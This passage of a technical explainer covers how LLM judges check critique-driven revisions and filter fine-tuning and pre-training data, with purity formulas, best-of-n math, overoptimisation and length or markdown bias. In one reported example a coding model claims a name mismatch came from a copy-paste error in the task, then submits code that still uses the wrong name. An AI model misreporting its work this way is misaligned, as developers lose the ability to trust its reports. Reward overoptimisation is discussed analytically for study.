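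"When water freezes, it spreads out and takes up more room. The extra room fills with air, which holds the ice up like a rubber ring."

A judge asked only whether the revision addresses the critique should answer yes, because the hard words are gone and the requested explanation is there. But the second sentence is false, because ice floats even without air in it.

| Question | Answer for this revision |
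|---|---|
| Was the critique right? | Yes, the original was too technical for a child |
| Did the edit respond to it? | Yes |
| Did the edit add a new fault? | Yes, the claim about air |
| Is the whole response better? | No, a true but difficult answer has become a simple false one |

If the developer pairs this revision with the original, DPO will train the model to prefer a false explanation to a true one.

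The revised answer can also meet a request that wasn't in the original prompt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right reply to that user, but training on it as an answer to the original prompt would teach the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each piece of real user feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. It judged that only 47.9% would, and a person who reviewed 165 of these decisions marked 86.1% correct.

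A critique can also be accurate but miss what matters. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at tasks with detailed rubrics. On tasks that required reasoning from specialised material, they measured the share of requirements failed in the first attempt that were met in the best later one. This share was 73.8% when the critic had the rubric and 36.8% when it did not, almost the same as the 36.5% for fresh attempts without feedback. A developer who finds that revisions rarely help should check the critic before concluding that the editing model is at fault. Giving the critic the judge's rubric is an easy first step.

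### Faults that a program can find

The check is much simpler when the fault is narrow. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to avoid any topic that its instructions ruled out. In one example, an adviser on British universities must not discuss American ones. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in which the chatbot broke such a rule in its last reply. The same model then criticised and rewrote that reply. The original and revised replies formed a preference pair for DPO, without a judge to rank them.

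The team dropped a conversation if the chatbot raised the banned topic before the last reply, if the original last reply did not mention it, or if the revised reply still mentioned it. The second condition tests the critique, because a reply that never mentioned the topic had no fault to fix.

To find mentions, the team used two measures of how much strings differ. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The team also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, using a similarity cut-off of 0.8. It chose this cut-off by checking how different values affected data quality.

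String measures can miss an indirect mention. If the adviser recommended Stanford, for example, only the embedding test might detect it, because "Stanford" looks nothing like "American universities". All of these tests would also accept a nonsensical revision if it avoided the topic. They still worked well enough for their purpose. After training, a 13-billion-parameter model instructed to avoid a topic mentioned it in 15% of test replies, down from 34% before, while GPT-4 did so in 13%.

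Embeddings are less suitable for general critiques. Scheurer and colleagues had used them successfully in earlier work, where they wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the ideal summary should contain. In a later experiment with feedback from many annotators, choosing the revision most similar to the feedback was no better than chance. For example, a good revision in response to a clear criticism such as "You left out the ending" would describe the ending and share few words with the criticism.

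The simplest test is whether the text changed at all. In Yen and colleagues' coding tasks, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash and 6% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 were exact copies of the failed attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never submitted a copy. Comparing two strings takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do this before running a judge model.

Programs can also count words and look for required phrases. These checks are useful because models often fail to make even a precisely specified edit. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models exact feedback over up to eight rounds of revision. Many still struggled to reach an exact length or meet requirements about particular words, although several kept improving in the later rounds.

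### Checking the correction instead of the critique

In mathematics, a developer can check whether the corrected solution is right without checking whether it responds to the critique. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in SCRIT, a method for training a model on its own critiques. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct received a problem, a solution to criticise and a correct reference solution. It went through the solution to be criticised step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a correction.

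The same model then read the correction without the reference solution, and the team kept the critique only if the model judged the correction fully correct. This final decision did not require a match with the known answer. Another model had produced the known answers, and people who checked 100 of them found that about 85% were right.

Of 665,000 critiques, 51.4% passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for grade-school problems and 27.1% for olympiad problems. Some of the olympiad corrections were no doubt wrong, but a judge may also reject a valid argument that it can't follow, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

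Tang and colleagues also measured how much the check improved training, which few other studies have done. They trained critics on 10,000 examples with and without the check. Removing it lowered the share of solutions that the critic handled correctly from 56.8% to 56.0%. On a harder test, where the critic also had to find the first wrong step, its score fell from 40.2 to 37.2. The check therefore mainly improved the critic's ability to locate errors.

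A critic can locate an error correctly and still fail to fix it. In one example, a critic picked out the same wrong step as the human annotators in a problem about handshakes, but misunderstood the mistake and gave the answer as 22 instead of 12. Checking the correction rejects this critique, which would have passed a check on the location alone. In SCRIT, however, a check on the correction can also pass a flawed critique, because the critic has seen a correct solution and can reach the correct answer without understanding what was wrong.

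### What the editor says has changed

People also ignore criticism when they edit. Shepherd's developers treated an author's later edit as a sign that a critique was valid, but the author may have changed something else. NVIDIA faced the same problem when it collected edits from paid annotators. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,461 responses that people edited using written feedback, usually from three other people. The editors did not record which feedback they had used, but each wrote a summary of their changes.

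The team had Llama 3.3 70B read the summary and decide whether it addressed each piece of feedback. They removed any feedback it did not address and kept the edit. This keeps the example usable because the edit still matches the remaining feedback. Checking the summary also takes less compute than comparing two long responses.

The summary may be inaccurate, especially if a model writes it. In one of Yen and colleagues' examples, the tests called a function by a name that Qwen3 Coder Flash had not used. The feedback showed the correct name. In its fourth attempt, the model wrote that the names did not match because of a copy-and-paste error in the task, then submitted code that still used the wrong name. A judge that read only the explanation could easily have concluded that the model had fixed the problem.

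HelpSteer3 also includes bad edits, which a developer can use to train or test a check. Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Other editors later redid the work, so the team had both a bad and a good edit of the same response. The bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it, while the good ones lengthened it by 33.

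Wang and colleagues also used unchanged copies as bad examples. A model they had trained to imitate the human edits returned about 30% of responses unaltered, even when the feedback named clear faults. They suspect it did so because most of the words in an edited response match the original, so a copy scores well on the measure that fine-tuning uses. The copying stopped after they trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and copies, and used it for reinforcement learning.

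### Planted errors and real complaints

Recent measurements show that a strong model can verify some edits well. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. Gemini swapped causes and effects, replaced names or numbers, reversed conditions and deleted crucial details. For example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

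Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the revisions. It received the faulty answer, the revision and feedback on how to fix the error. Its instructions were to state what the user wanted, compare the two versions and look for new errors before giving a score from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no verdict.

On 94 revisions of answers with planted errors, the judge's verdicts agreed with human ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On 63 revisions that followed feedback from real users, kappa was only 0.24. The difference is large, though both samples are small. With a planted error, the judge has exact information about what the right answer should contain. A real user may write only "that is incorrect", so the judge has to identify the fault as well as check the repair.

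Planted errors may also be easier to recognise. Tang and colleagues trained critics on errors that a model had inserted into correct solutions. The errors were mostly simple and repetitive, such as arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, and the resulting critics corrected fewer solutions as the training data grew. A developer who tests a check only on planted errors will probably overestimate how well it works.

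Overall accuracy can mislead for a similar reason. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that a model was 97% accurate at labelling whether programmers had acted on review comments. But 65.3% of the comments were on files that nobody changed afterwards, and the procedure labelled valid comments on those files as not addressed without examining any edit. If all the labels for unchanged files were right, accuracy on the remaining comments would be about 91%. The model's labels suggest that programmers acted on 60% of human comments but at most 19.2% of those from any of the AI tools.

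### Fixing one thing and breaking another

Yen and colleagues used a more detailed check, in which Claude Opus 5.5 listed every change that the feedback requested and assessed whether each request was valid. It then rated whether the revision met each request fully, partly or not at all, and quoted the revision as evidence. The researchers did not show the model which system had written the revision or whether the revision had passed. All 2,029 quotations appeared in the revisions, so the model had at least not invented its evidence.

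Before counting, the team removed revisions of defective tasks. Of the 973 that remained, 131 followed feedback with no valid request, which means that roughly one in seven could not have passed a sensible check. The other 842 divided as follows:

| Result | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met none of the outstanding requests | 186 | 22% |
| Met at least one, fully or partly | 289 | 34% |
| Met every request in full | 367 | 44% |

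Some of the failures were obvious. In one task, GPT-5.2 acted as an assistant that gave advice on side jobs and was told to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. According to the feedback, GPT-5.2 should have declined, but it kept answering the question in its revisions and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions. Each revision differed from the last, so a test for copied text would have passed them all.

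Many revisions that met every request in the critique still failed the task, because the edit had broken something that was right before. This happened mostly in tasks with several requirements and less often in coding. Checking a revision only against the critique can't detect these failures, so the developer has to run the whole rubric again, including the criteria that the original response had passed.

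These labels come from models. A second Claude model put 80% of a sample of revisions in the same category, with a kappa of 0.73, but the kappa was only 0.53 for tasks that required specialised reasoning. Because both models are versions of Claude, they may share mistakes. Checking revisions is hard for people too, and the annotators in the user-feedback study said they could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors, because the responses were long and covered many subjects.

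### Why a general comparison is not enough

When two responses differ only in the fault, a developer can avoid all these questions by asking a pairwise judge which is better. In the user-feedback study, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer to the one with a planted error at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error.

The judge did much worse when both responses were revisions. The researchers selected cases in which a revision written with feedback had fixed the planted error and one written without feedback had not. The judge chose the fixed response 80.9% of the time for revisions by the small model Qwen3-8B, but only 54.6% of the time for those by Gemini 3 Flash. In the Gemini comparisons, the unfixed response won 39.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. Revisions change wording and layout throughout a response, and the researchers think the judge gave these changes too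 much weight.

On real user feedback, the judge chose the response labelled as fixed in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are much less certain, because the labels came from the check that barely agreed with people on real feedback.

The judge also had more trouble with errors that are hard to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed one 87.7% of the time for errors that Gemini could repair without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors that Gemini needed feedback to repair. A model is therefore less reliable as a judge in the cases where a critique is most useful, and giving it the critique during the check should help.

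### An order for the checks

It makes sense to ask the narrow questions first and compare whole responses last. For one response with five revisions, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Discard any revision that is identical to the original, and run whatever tests a program can do.
2. Ask a judge once whether the critique is correct and would apply to anyone who wrote the same prompt. If not, discard the critique and all the revisions based on it.
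3. For each revision, have the judge list the requests in the critique and quote the passage that meets each one.
4. Take the best revision that meets every request and check it against the full rubric.
5. Compare that revision with the original in both orders, and keep it only if it wins both times.

This takes up to nine judge calls: one for the critique, five for the revisions, one for the rubric and two for the comparison. Scheurer and colleagues' score takes 25, because the judge answers five versions of the question about each of five revisions. The nine calls may not use less compute overall, because each produces more text. But with them you can see which of the four questions caused a failure.

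The developer should also label a sample of revisions by hand, using critiques from the actual dataset. The sample should include some edits that ignore the critique and some that follow it but add a mistake, like the sentence about air in the ice. A judge that accepts most of these flawed edits is not ready to select training data.

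## Deciding how much data to keep

Once every example has a score, the developer has to choose a cut-off. A low cut-off lets in bad examples, while a high one throws away good examples and leaves less to train on. The best choice depends on the judge's accuracy and the quality of the original data.

### How the starting data limits a filter

Purity is the share of good examples among those a filter keeps. Suppose that a share p of the examples are good, and that the filter keeps a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones. Out of N examples, it keeps ptN good ones and (1 − p)fN bad ones, so

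purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Take a judge that keeps 90% of good examples and 30% of bad ones (t = 0.9 and f = 0.3), and give it 1,000 examples from each of two sources:

| | Mostly good source (p = 0.7) | Mostly bad source (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples kept | 630 of 700 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad examples kept | 90 of 300 | 270 of 900 |
| Purity | 87.5% | 25% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but three quarters of what it keeps from the mostly bad source is bad.

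Filtering multiplies the odds, the ratio of good to bad examples, by t/f. Here t/f is 3, so 7:3 becomes 7:1 and 1:9 becomes 1:3. Reaching 90% purity (9:1) from the mostly bad source would require a t/f of 81, so a judge that still kept 90% of the good examples could keep only 1.1% of the bad ones. The same judge will probably repeat most of its mistakes when it reads a text again, so running it twice would help much less than if its mistakes were different each time.

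A developer can estimate all three numbers by labelling a random sample of the unfiltered data. Labelling only the examples that passed gives the purity but doesn't show how many good examples the filter removed.

### A filter that kept only perfect scores

In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) used a judge to filter test questions about two technical books, because some were vague or made no sense without the passage they came from. Llama 3.1 70B rated each question and its answer from 1 to 10, and the team kept only those that scored 10. This cut one set from 425 questions to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. These questions were not training data, but a score cutoff reduces a training set in the same way.

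Human experts had marked 9 of 50 questions from the smaller set and 15 of 50 from the larger one as ill-formed. The filter removed about 71% of these. Assuming that the samples were typical and that the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed questions in both sets, this is what remained:

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 425 | 2,269 |
| Ill-formed before filtering | about 77 (18%) | about 681 (30%) |
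| Questions after filtering | 313 | 1,554 |
| Ill-formed after filtering | about 22 (7%) | about 197 (13%) |

So even among questions with a perfect score, roughly one in fourteen of the smaller set and one in eight of the larger set may be ill-formed. The filter also removed 112 questions from the smaller set, and by the same estimate about half of those were sound.

These figures are rough because the experts found only 24 ill-formed questions in all. The filter's true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

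### What best-of-n selection gains

Best-of-n selection has no fixed cut-off. How much it improves quality depends on n and on the judge.

Suppose that the judge's scores and the responses' true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A response with a score of s then has an expected quality of r × s. Since best-of-n selection picks the highest of n scores,

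expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

The expected maximum is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. With a correlation of r = 0.5, the gains are 0.51, 0.88 and 1.25 standard deviations. Going from 4 responses to 16 takes four times the compute but raises the gain by only about 70%. Keeping 4 responses and improving the judge's correlation from 0.5 to 0.86 would raise the gain by the same amount. UltraFeedback's reward model showed similar diminishing returns. The second response added 8 points to the win rate, and the next fourteen together added 7 more.

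The formula uses the correlation between scores and quality among responses to a single prompt. Published correlations usually cover many prompts, and can be high just because a model answers some prompts much better than others. A developer who puts a published figure into the formula may therefore expect too much from filtering.

The formula also shows that the winner's score exaggerates its quality. With r = 0.5, the winner of sixteen scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.88 standard deviations above average. The average score of a selected dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much the selection helped.

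### When the worst errors have the highest scores

All this assumes that high scores are as trustworthy as middling ones. The useless responses that scored 10 in UltraFeedback were an extreme exception. The same problem can occur without any error in the data if the judge reliably gives top scores to bad responses that have some particular feature.

Suppose 1% of responses have such a feature, always beat the others because of it, and are three standard deviations worse than average. The rest follow the normal model with r = 0.5.

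| Responses per prompt | Expected gain without the flaw | Chance that the winner has the flaw | Expected gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 8% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 15% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 63% | −1.44 |

Quality improves up to about eight responses and then gets worse. With a hundred, the response the judge scores highest usually has the flaw, and the developer would do much better to pick one at random. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the judge's scores, because they keep going up.

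Researchers call this overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used them for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. As they selected or trained harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Reinforcement learning carries an extra risk because it can make a rewarded flaw more common. This happened with the stock phrases in Constitutional AI's replies, and it may be why the story-writing model that Raychev and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge later got worse.

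One precaution is to select less sharply. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, sample examples at random instead of taking those with the highest scores, but make high-scoring ones more likely:

probability of selection ∝ e^(s/τ)

where s is the example's normalised score and τ is a temperature that the developer chooses. With τ = 1, an example that scores one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be selected. With τ = 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely. Overrated examples still get in, but they don't crowd out everything else. Guo and colleagues adopted this approach on the strength of earlier work, and their main experiments compare it with uniform sampling, not with a hard cut-off.

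### Rejecting the worst is easier than choosing the best

Another precaution is to use the judge only to remove bad examples. When Devine had GPT-4 rank the same responses repeatedly, it was more consistent about which was worst than about which was best.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar pattern when comparing models. For each of 712 interview excerpts, five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the sentences, and people rated 60 of them. People and Claude both ranked Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the bottom two, but they disagreed about the order of the top three. People ranked GPT-5.1 first, while Claude ranked it third. Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to eliminating weak models than to making the final choice.

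The evidence is thin, because two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten. Gemini's sentences also often broke off, which is an easy fault to spot. Claude sometimes gave full marks to individual sentences that people rated poorly, so a developer can't assume that it would reject the right training examples. Its coherence score was useless for filtering, since 59 of the 60 sentences got full marks.

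Still, the advice is consistent with how overoptimisation works. A developer can set a low cut-off to remove clear failures, then choose among the remaining examples at random or by another measure.

### AlpaGasus and the 4.5 cut-off

The calculations so far concern the quality of the selected data, not whether it produces a better model. One of the first studies to test that with a judge, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), had encouraging results. Alpaca, the small chat model from the Shepherd study, had been trained on 52,002 examples written by an older OpenAI model, and many of the responses were wrong or irrelevant. *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to score the accuracy of each one from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5.

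GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained on the filtered data to those of models trained on the full dataset, on all four sets of chat prompts. People compared the larger models' answers to 160 prompts, and the filtered version won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. The smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, got these benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | 9,000 random examples | 9,000 filtered examples | All 52,000 |
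|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The filtered data beat the random sample on every benchmark, though the coding difference is only one problem out of 164. Compared with the full dataset, it scored slightly higher on three benchmarks and two points lower on knowledge. Filtering also cut training time from 80 minutes to 14, which may be reason enough to filter when the results are this close.

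Chen and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples and gave a model about as good as the full dataset did. They couldn't test a dataset size between those given by the two cut-offs, because ChatGPT scored in half points and about 30,000 examples scored exactly 4.0. Claude 2, which they tested as an alternative judge, used only whole points. A developer who wanted 20,000 examples would need a finer scale or a way to rank examples with the same score.

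When the team trained on random subsets of the filtered data, 6,000 examples were enough to match the full dataset, and 9,000 did better than 6,000. More good examples would probably have helped, but lowering the score cutoff by one step also let in many bad ones.

A single cut-off can also remove more examples from some subjects than from others. The filter kept 17.7% of all examples but only 11.8% of the programming examples, which left 85 about programming. Chen and colleagues think this is why the filtered model had no advantage on coding prompts in GPT-4's comparisons. A separate cut-off for each subject would avoid the problem.

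### The thousand longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got better results without a judge. They trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared it with copies trained on the 1,000 examples ChatGPT scored highest, on all of Alpaca, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples people carefully selected or wrote.

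GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred the answers of the model trained on the longest responses to those of the other three models. Against LIMA, this model won 46.3% of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 28.3%. ChatGPT had given most of the longest responses a score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them.

GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which could make this result misleading. However, the model trained on LIMA wrote answers about as long as the new model's and still lost. People told to ignore length also preferred the new model to the one trained on all of Alpaca, choosing it in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. They did not compare it with the model trained on ChatGPT's selection.

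A likely explanation is that ChatGPT was scoring accuracy, and a one-word answer can be accurate but teach a model very little about how to respond. On Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better responses, the longest examples had a smaller advantage over those that ChatGPT scored highest.

### Random selection from larger datasets

Alpaca is small by current standards. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Nearly all the methods struggled to do significantly better than random selection, though they had shown clear gains on smaller datasets.

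Xia and colleagues left out methods that need a strong outside judge, because scoring that much data would have cost too much. But they did test SelectIT, which uses a model as a judge. It asks the model to rate each example from 1 to 5 under several prompts, and lowers the score if the ratings vary. A stronger judge might have done better.

Two other findings help set a cut-off. When the data came from many sources, choosing varied examples mattered more than choosing high-scoring ones. Keeping longer examples also reliably helped, especially with a fairly weak starting model such as Llama 3 8B.

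A small experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows why it is important to compare selected data with a random sample of the same size. The researchers rated 62,562 written-out reasoning examples for how well structured they were and trained a model on the top 15,607, about a quarter of the total. It scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on all of them. The researchers had predicted that selection would beat random sampling by more than two points, but a model trained on a random 15,607 examples scored 69.0. That difference was well within the noise, so the smaller dataset's strong result can't be credited to the selection method.

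### Selecting for a particular task

Methods that take the model's intended use into account have done better. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested. The best method, RDS+, requires a few examples of the target task. It compares them with the training data using the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It then cycles through the target examples, adding the most similar training example for each one.

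Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, about 6% of the data, gave an average score of 50.8, compared with 50.9 for training on everything. With more than a million examples, RDS+ beat the full dataset. It also beat random selection at every size, but calculating the hidden states takes a lot of computing power. With that included, RDS+ was only worth using to select about 326,000 examples or more. For a smaller selection, the developer would do better to use the computing power to train on more random examples.

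Training on a selected subset doesn't always beat training on the full dataset. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), a newer method chose 100,000 examples from two million and beat the full dataset by 0.61 points. It beat RDS+ by 1.54 points, so RDS+ did worse than the full dataset.

ICLHerd, from Wen and Mou, tries to make the selected data resemble the target examples as a group. It also penalises examples that are too similar to those it has already picked. The pool had 5.8 million examples, from which each method chose 10,000 for each of five tasks. These are the average scores of the trained Qwen3 models:

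| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| RDS+ | 32.8 | 31.3 | 40.2 |
| ICLHerd | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.9 |

The gains over random selection are much larger than in the other studies, but they depend on the task. With the smallest model, ICLHerd raised the score for school mathematics from 40.3 to 59.1, but for general chat only from 20.4 to 21.7. Most of the pool was already general instruction data, so a random sample suited chat well. In mathematics, ten target examples worked almost as well as 7,473, so the method is practical for a developer who has few of them.

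Wen and Mou found a quick way to compare data selections, though they did not test a judge. They put a few of the selected examples in a model's prompt and measured how well the model then predicted the target examples. On mathematics, this ranked six selection methods in the same order as full training did, in 4 minutes instead of 59. On multilingual questions, the order was nearly the same. A developer could also use this method to compare cut-offs.

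### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting data. Alpaca had many bad responses, so removing them helped. If 95% of the examples are already good, the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 raises purity only to 98.3% and discards a tenth of the good examples. When Chen and colleagues filtered a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, the selected quarter of the data did about as well as the whole. That saves training time but is a much weaker result than on the original dataset.

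The tests differ as well. AlpaGasus looked best in chat comparisons, where a few thousand good examples can teach a model the right style, and worst on factual knowledge, where training on the full dataset worked better. A single quality score also doesn't reflect what the developer wants the model to do. An excellent poem and an excellent proof might both score 5, but only the proof is much use for training a mathematics model. Unlike random selection, RDS+ and ICLHerd use target examples that show what the developer wants. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do, particularly since a developer could give a judge the same examples.

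Keeping the highest-scoring examples can also leave many near-duplicates in the data, because a judge that scores one example at a time doesn't account for similar examples already selected.

### Preference pairs without a judge

A developer may not need scores to build preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when the better one is weak. A developer can take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and always label the stronger model's response as chosen. In the Olmo 3 experiment, pairing responses from Qwen3 32B and a tiny model this way improved the model being trained, even though imitating the same chosen responses made it worse.

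This method has no cut-off to set, but some labels will be wrong because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. If the stronger model is better 85% of the time, 85% of the labels will be right without a judge. A judge is worth paying for only if its labels are more accurate than that, which is harder to achieve when the gap between the two models is larger.

Two results show where a judge can still help. Devine's GPT-4 rankings gave better results than always preferring the stronger model's response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* discusses earlier work on pairs in which both responses were wrong but one was closer to the truth. Labels from a GPT-4 judge worked best for those pairs.

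### Scoring a sample of the web

Pre-training datasets are too large for a strong judge model to read in full, so the usual solution is to have the judge score a sample, then train a small, fast model to predict its scores for the rest. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English, made this approach popular. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) followed FineWeb-Edu's procedure closely for German.

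Llama 3.3 70B scored 500,000 random pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. Three small models, each trained to predict one of these scores, then rated 496 million pages, so Llama scored only about one page in a thousand. The strictest selection kept only the pages that passed on all three criteria, about 5% of the total.

The small models are less accurate than the judge they imitate, especially on the harder criteria. Their F1 score, which combines purity with the share of good pages kept, was 90 for coherence but 72 for educational quality. If purity and the share kept were equal, the large judge would have rejected about 28% of the pages that the small models passed as educational.

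Even so, the filters worked. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each selection, repeating the smaller ones as needed:

| Selection | Unique tokens | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 34.35 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 36.48 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 38.04 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 38.62 |
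| All three | 28 billion | 39.24 |

The strictest selection did best, by 4.9 points, although the model trained on each page between three and four times. The advantage was 5.1 points for a model with a billion parameters. Doubling the training to about seven passes improved the results further. Starting with random pages and switching to the strictest selection halfway through did worse than using the selected pages throughout.

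These gains are much larger than most gains in fine-tuning, probably because a typical web page is much worse than a typical fine-tuning example. But how well a strict filter works depends on its judge. The team also tested German pages that another group had selected with smaller models, and these averaged 33.14, worse than random pages.

Guo and colleagues built their small scorer from comparisons instead of scores. People compared about 30 pairs of texts each for code, mathematics and logic. GPT-4o derived written criteria from these comparisons, and Qwen2.5-72B used the criteria to judge 25,000 more pairs per area. Guo and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on those verdicts to score single texts. It agreed with people on 90.0% of test pairs, compared with 87.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. The test included only pairs on which three people had all agreed, so harder cases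 would probably lower both figures.

The team then continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text sampled using these scores. It averaged 53.9 on coding, compared with 44.2 after training on the same amount of randomly chosen code. In mathematics and logic, the selected text improved the model, while random text made it slightly worse.

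## When judges favour length, style and related models

When a judge favours a surface feature, such as length or bullet points, the data it selects has more of that feature than the original data, even if the preference is slight. Changing the cut-off doesn't correct the preference. A model trained on the selected data copies the feature, and a judge with the same preference then gives that model higher scores.

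### How a small preference grows

Suppose a filter is applied to 500 long responses and 500 short ones, and the two groups are equally good. The filter keeps 60% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones, which leaves 300 long and 200 short, so the selected data is 60% long. If a model trained on this data writes long responses at the same rate, and its responses go through the same filter, the next dataset will be 69% long. Each round multiplies the odds of a long response by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

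| Rounds of filtering and training | Long responses | Responses that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 88% | 57.7% |

The rising pass rate looks like steady improvement, although quality has not changed at all.

A reward model can learn a preference for lists from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing lists or bold text from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses differed only in whether they used a list, the model chose the one with the list 51.0% of the time. The team then added pairs in which the list was the only difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they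 made up 0.7%.

The researchers then used their reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting pairs with DPO. Every trained model used more lists and bold text than the original Llama, even when the reward model's own training data contained neither. Deleting a feature from that data therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

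### Length and formatting with the content held fixed

A judge that usually picks the longer response may be right to do so. Zhang and colleagues report that on Chatbot Arena, the responses people preferred averaged 192 words and the others averaged 160. Measuring bias therefore requires pairs that differ in length or style but not in content.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on such pairs. In the length pairs, one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. In the formatting pairs, one version used markdown headings, bold text and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share against it, so zero means no preference.

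| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges preferred markdown, but they differed on length. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges considered more than word count, choosing a complete answer over a copy of it cut off partway at least 88% of the time.

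Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, included newer judges. They built answers from true and false statements, then gave some of the answers extra clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information. GPT-4o-mini preferred the version with the extra clauses in every pair with equal content. It marked down obvious padding, however, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no preference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the plainer answers. The samples for the strongest judges were tiny, with only one set of 30 answers for Opus.

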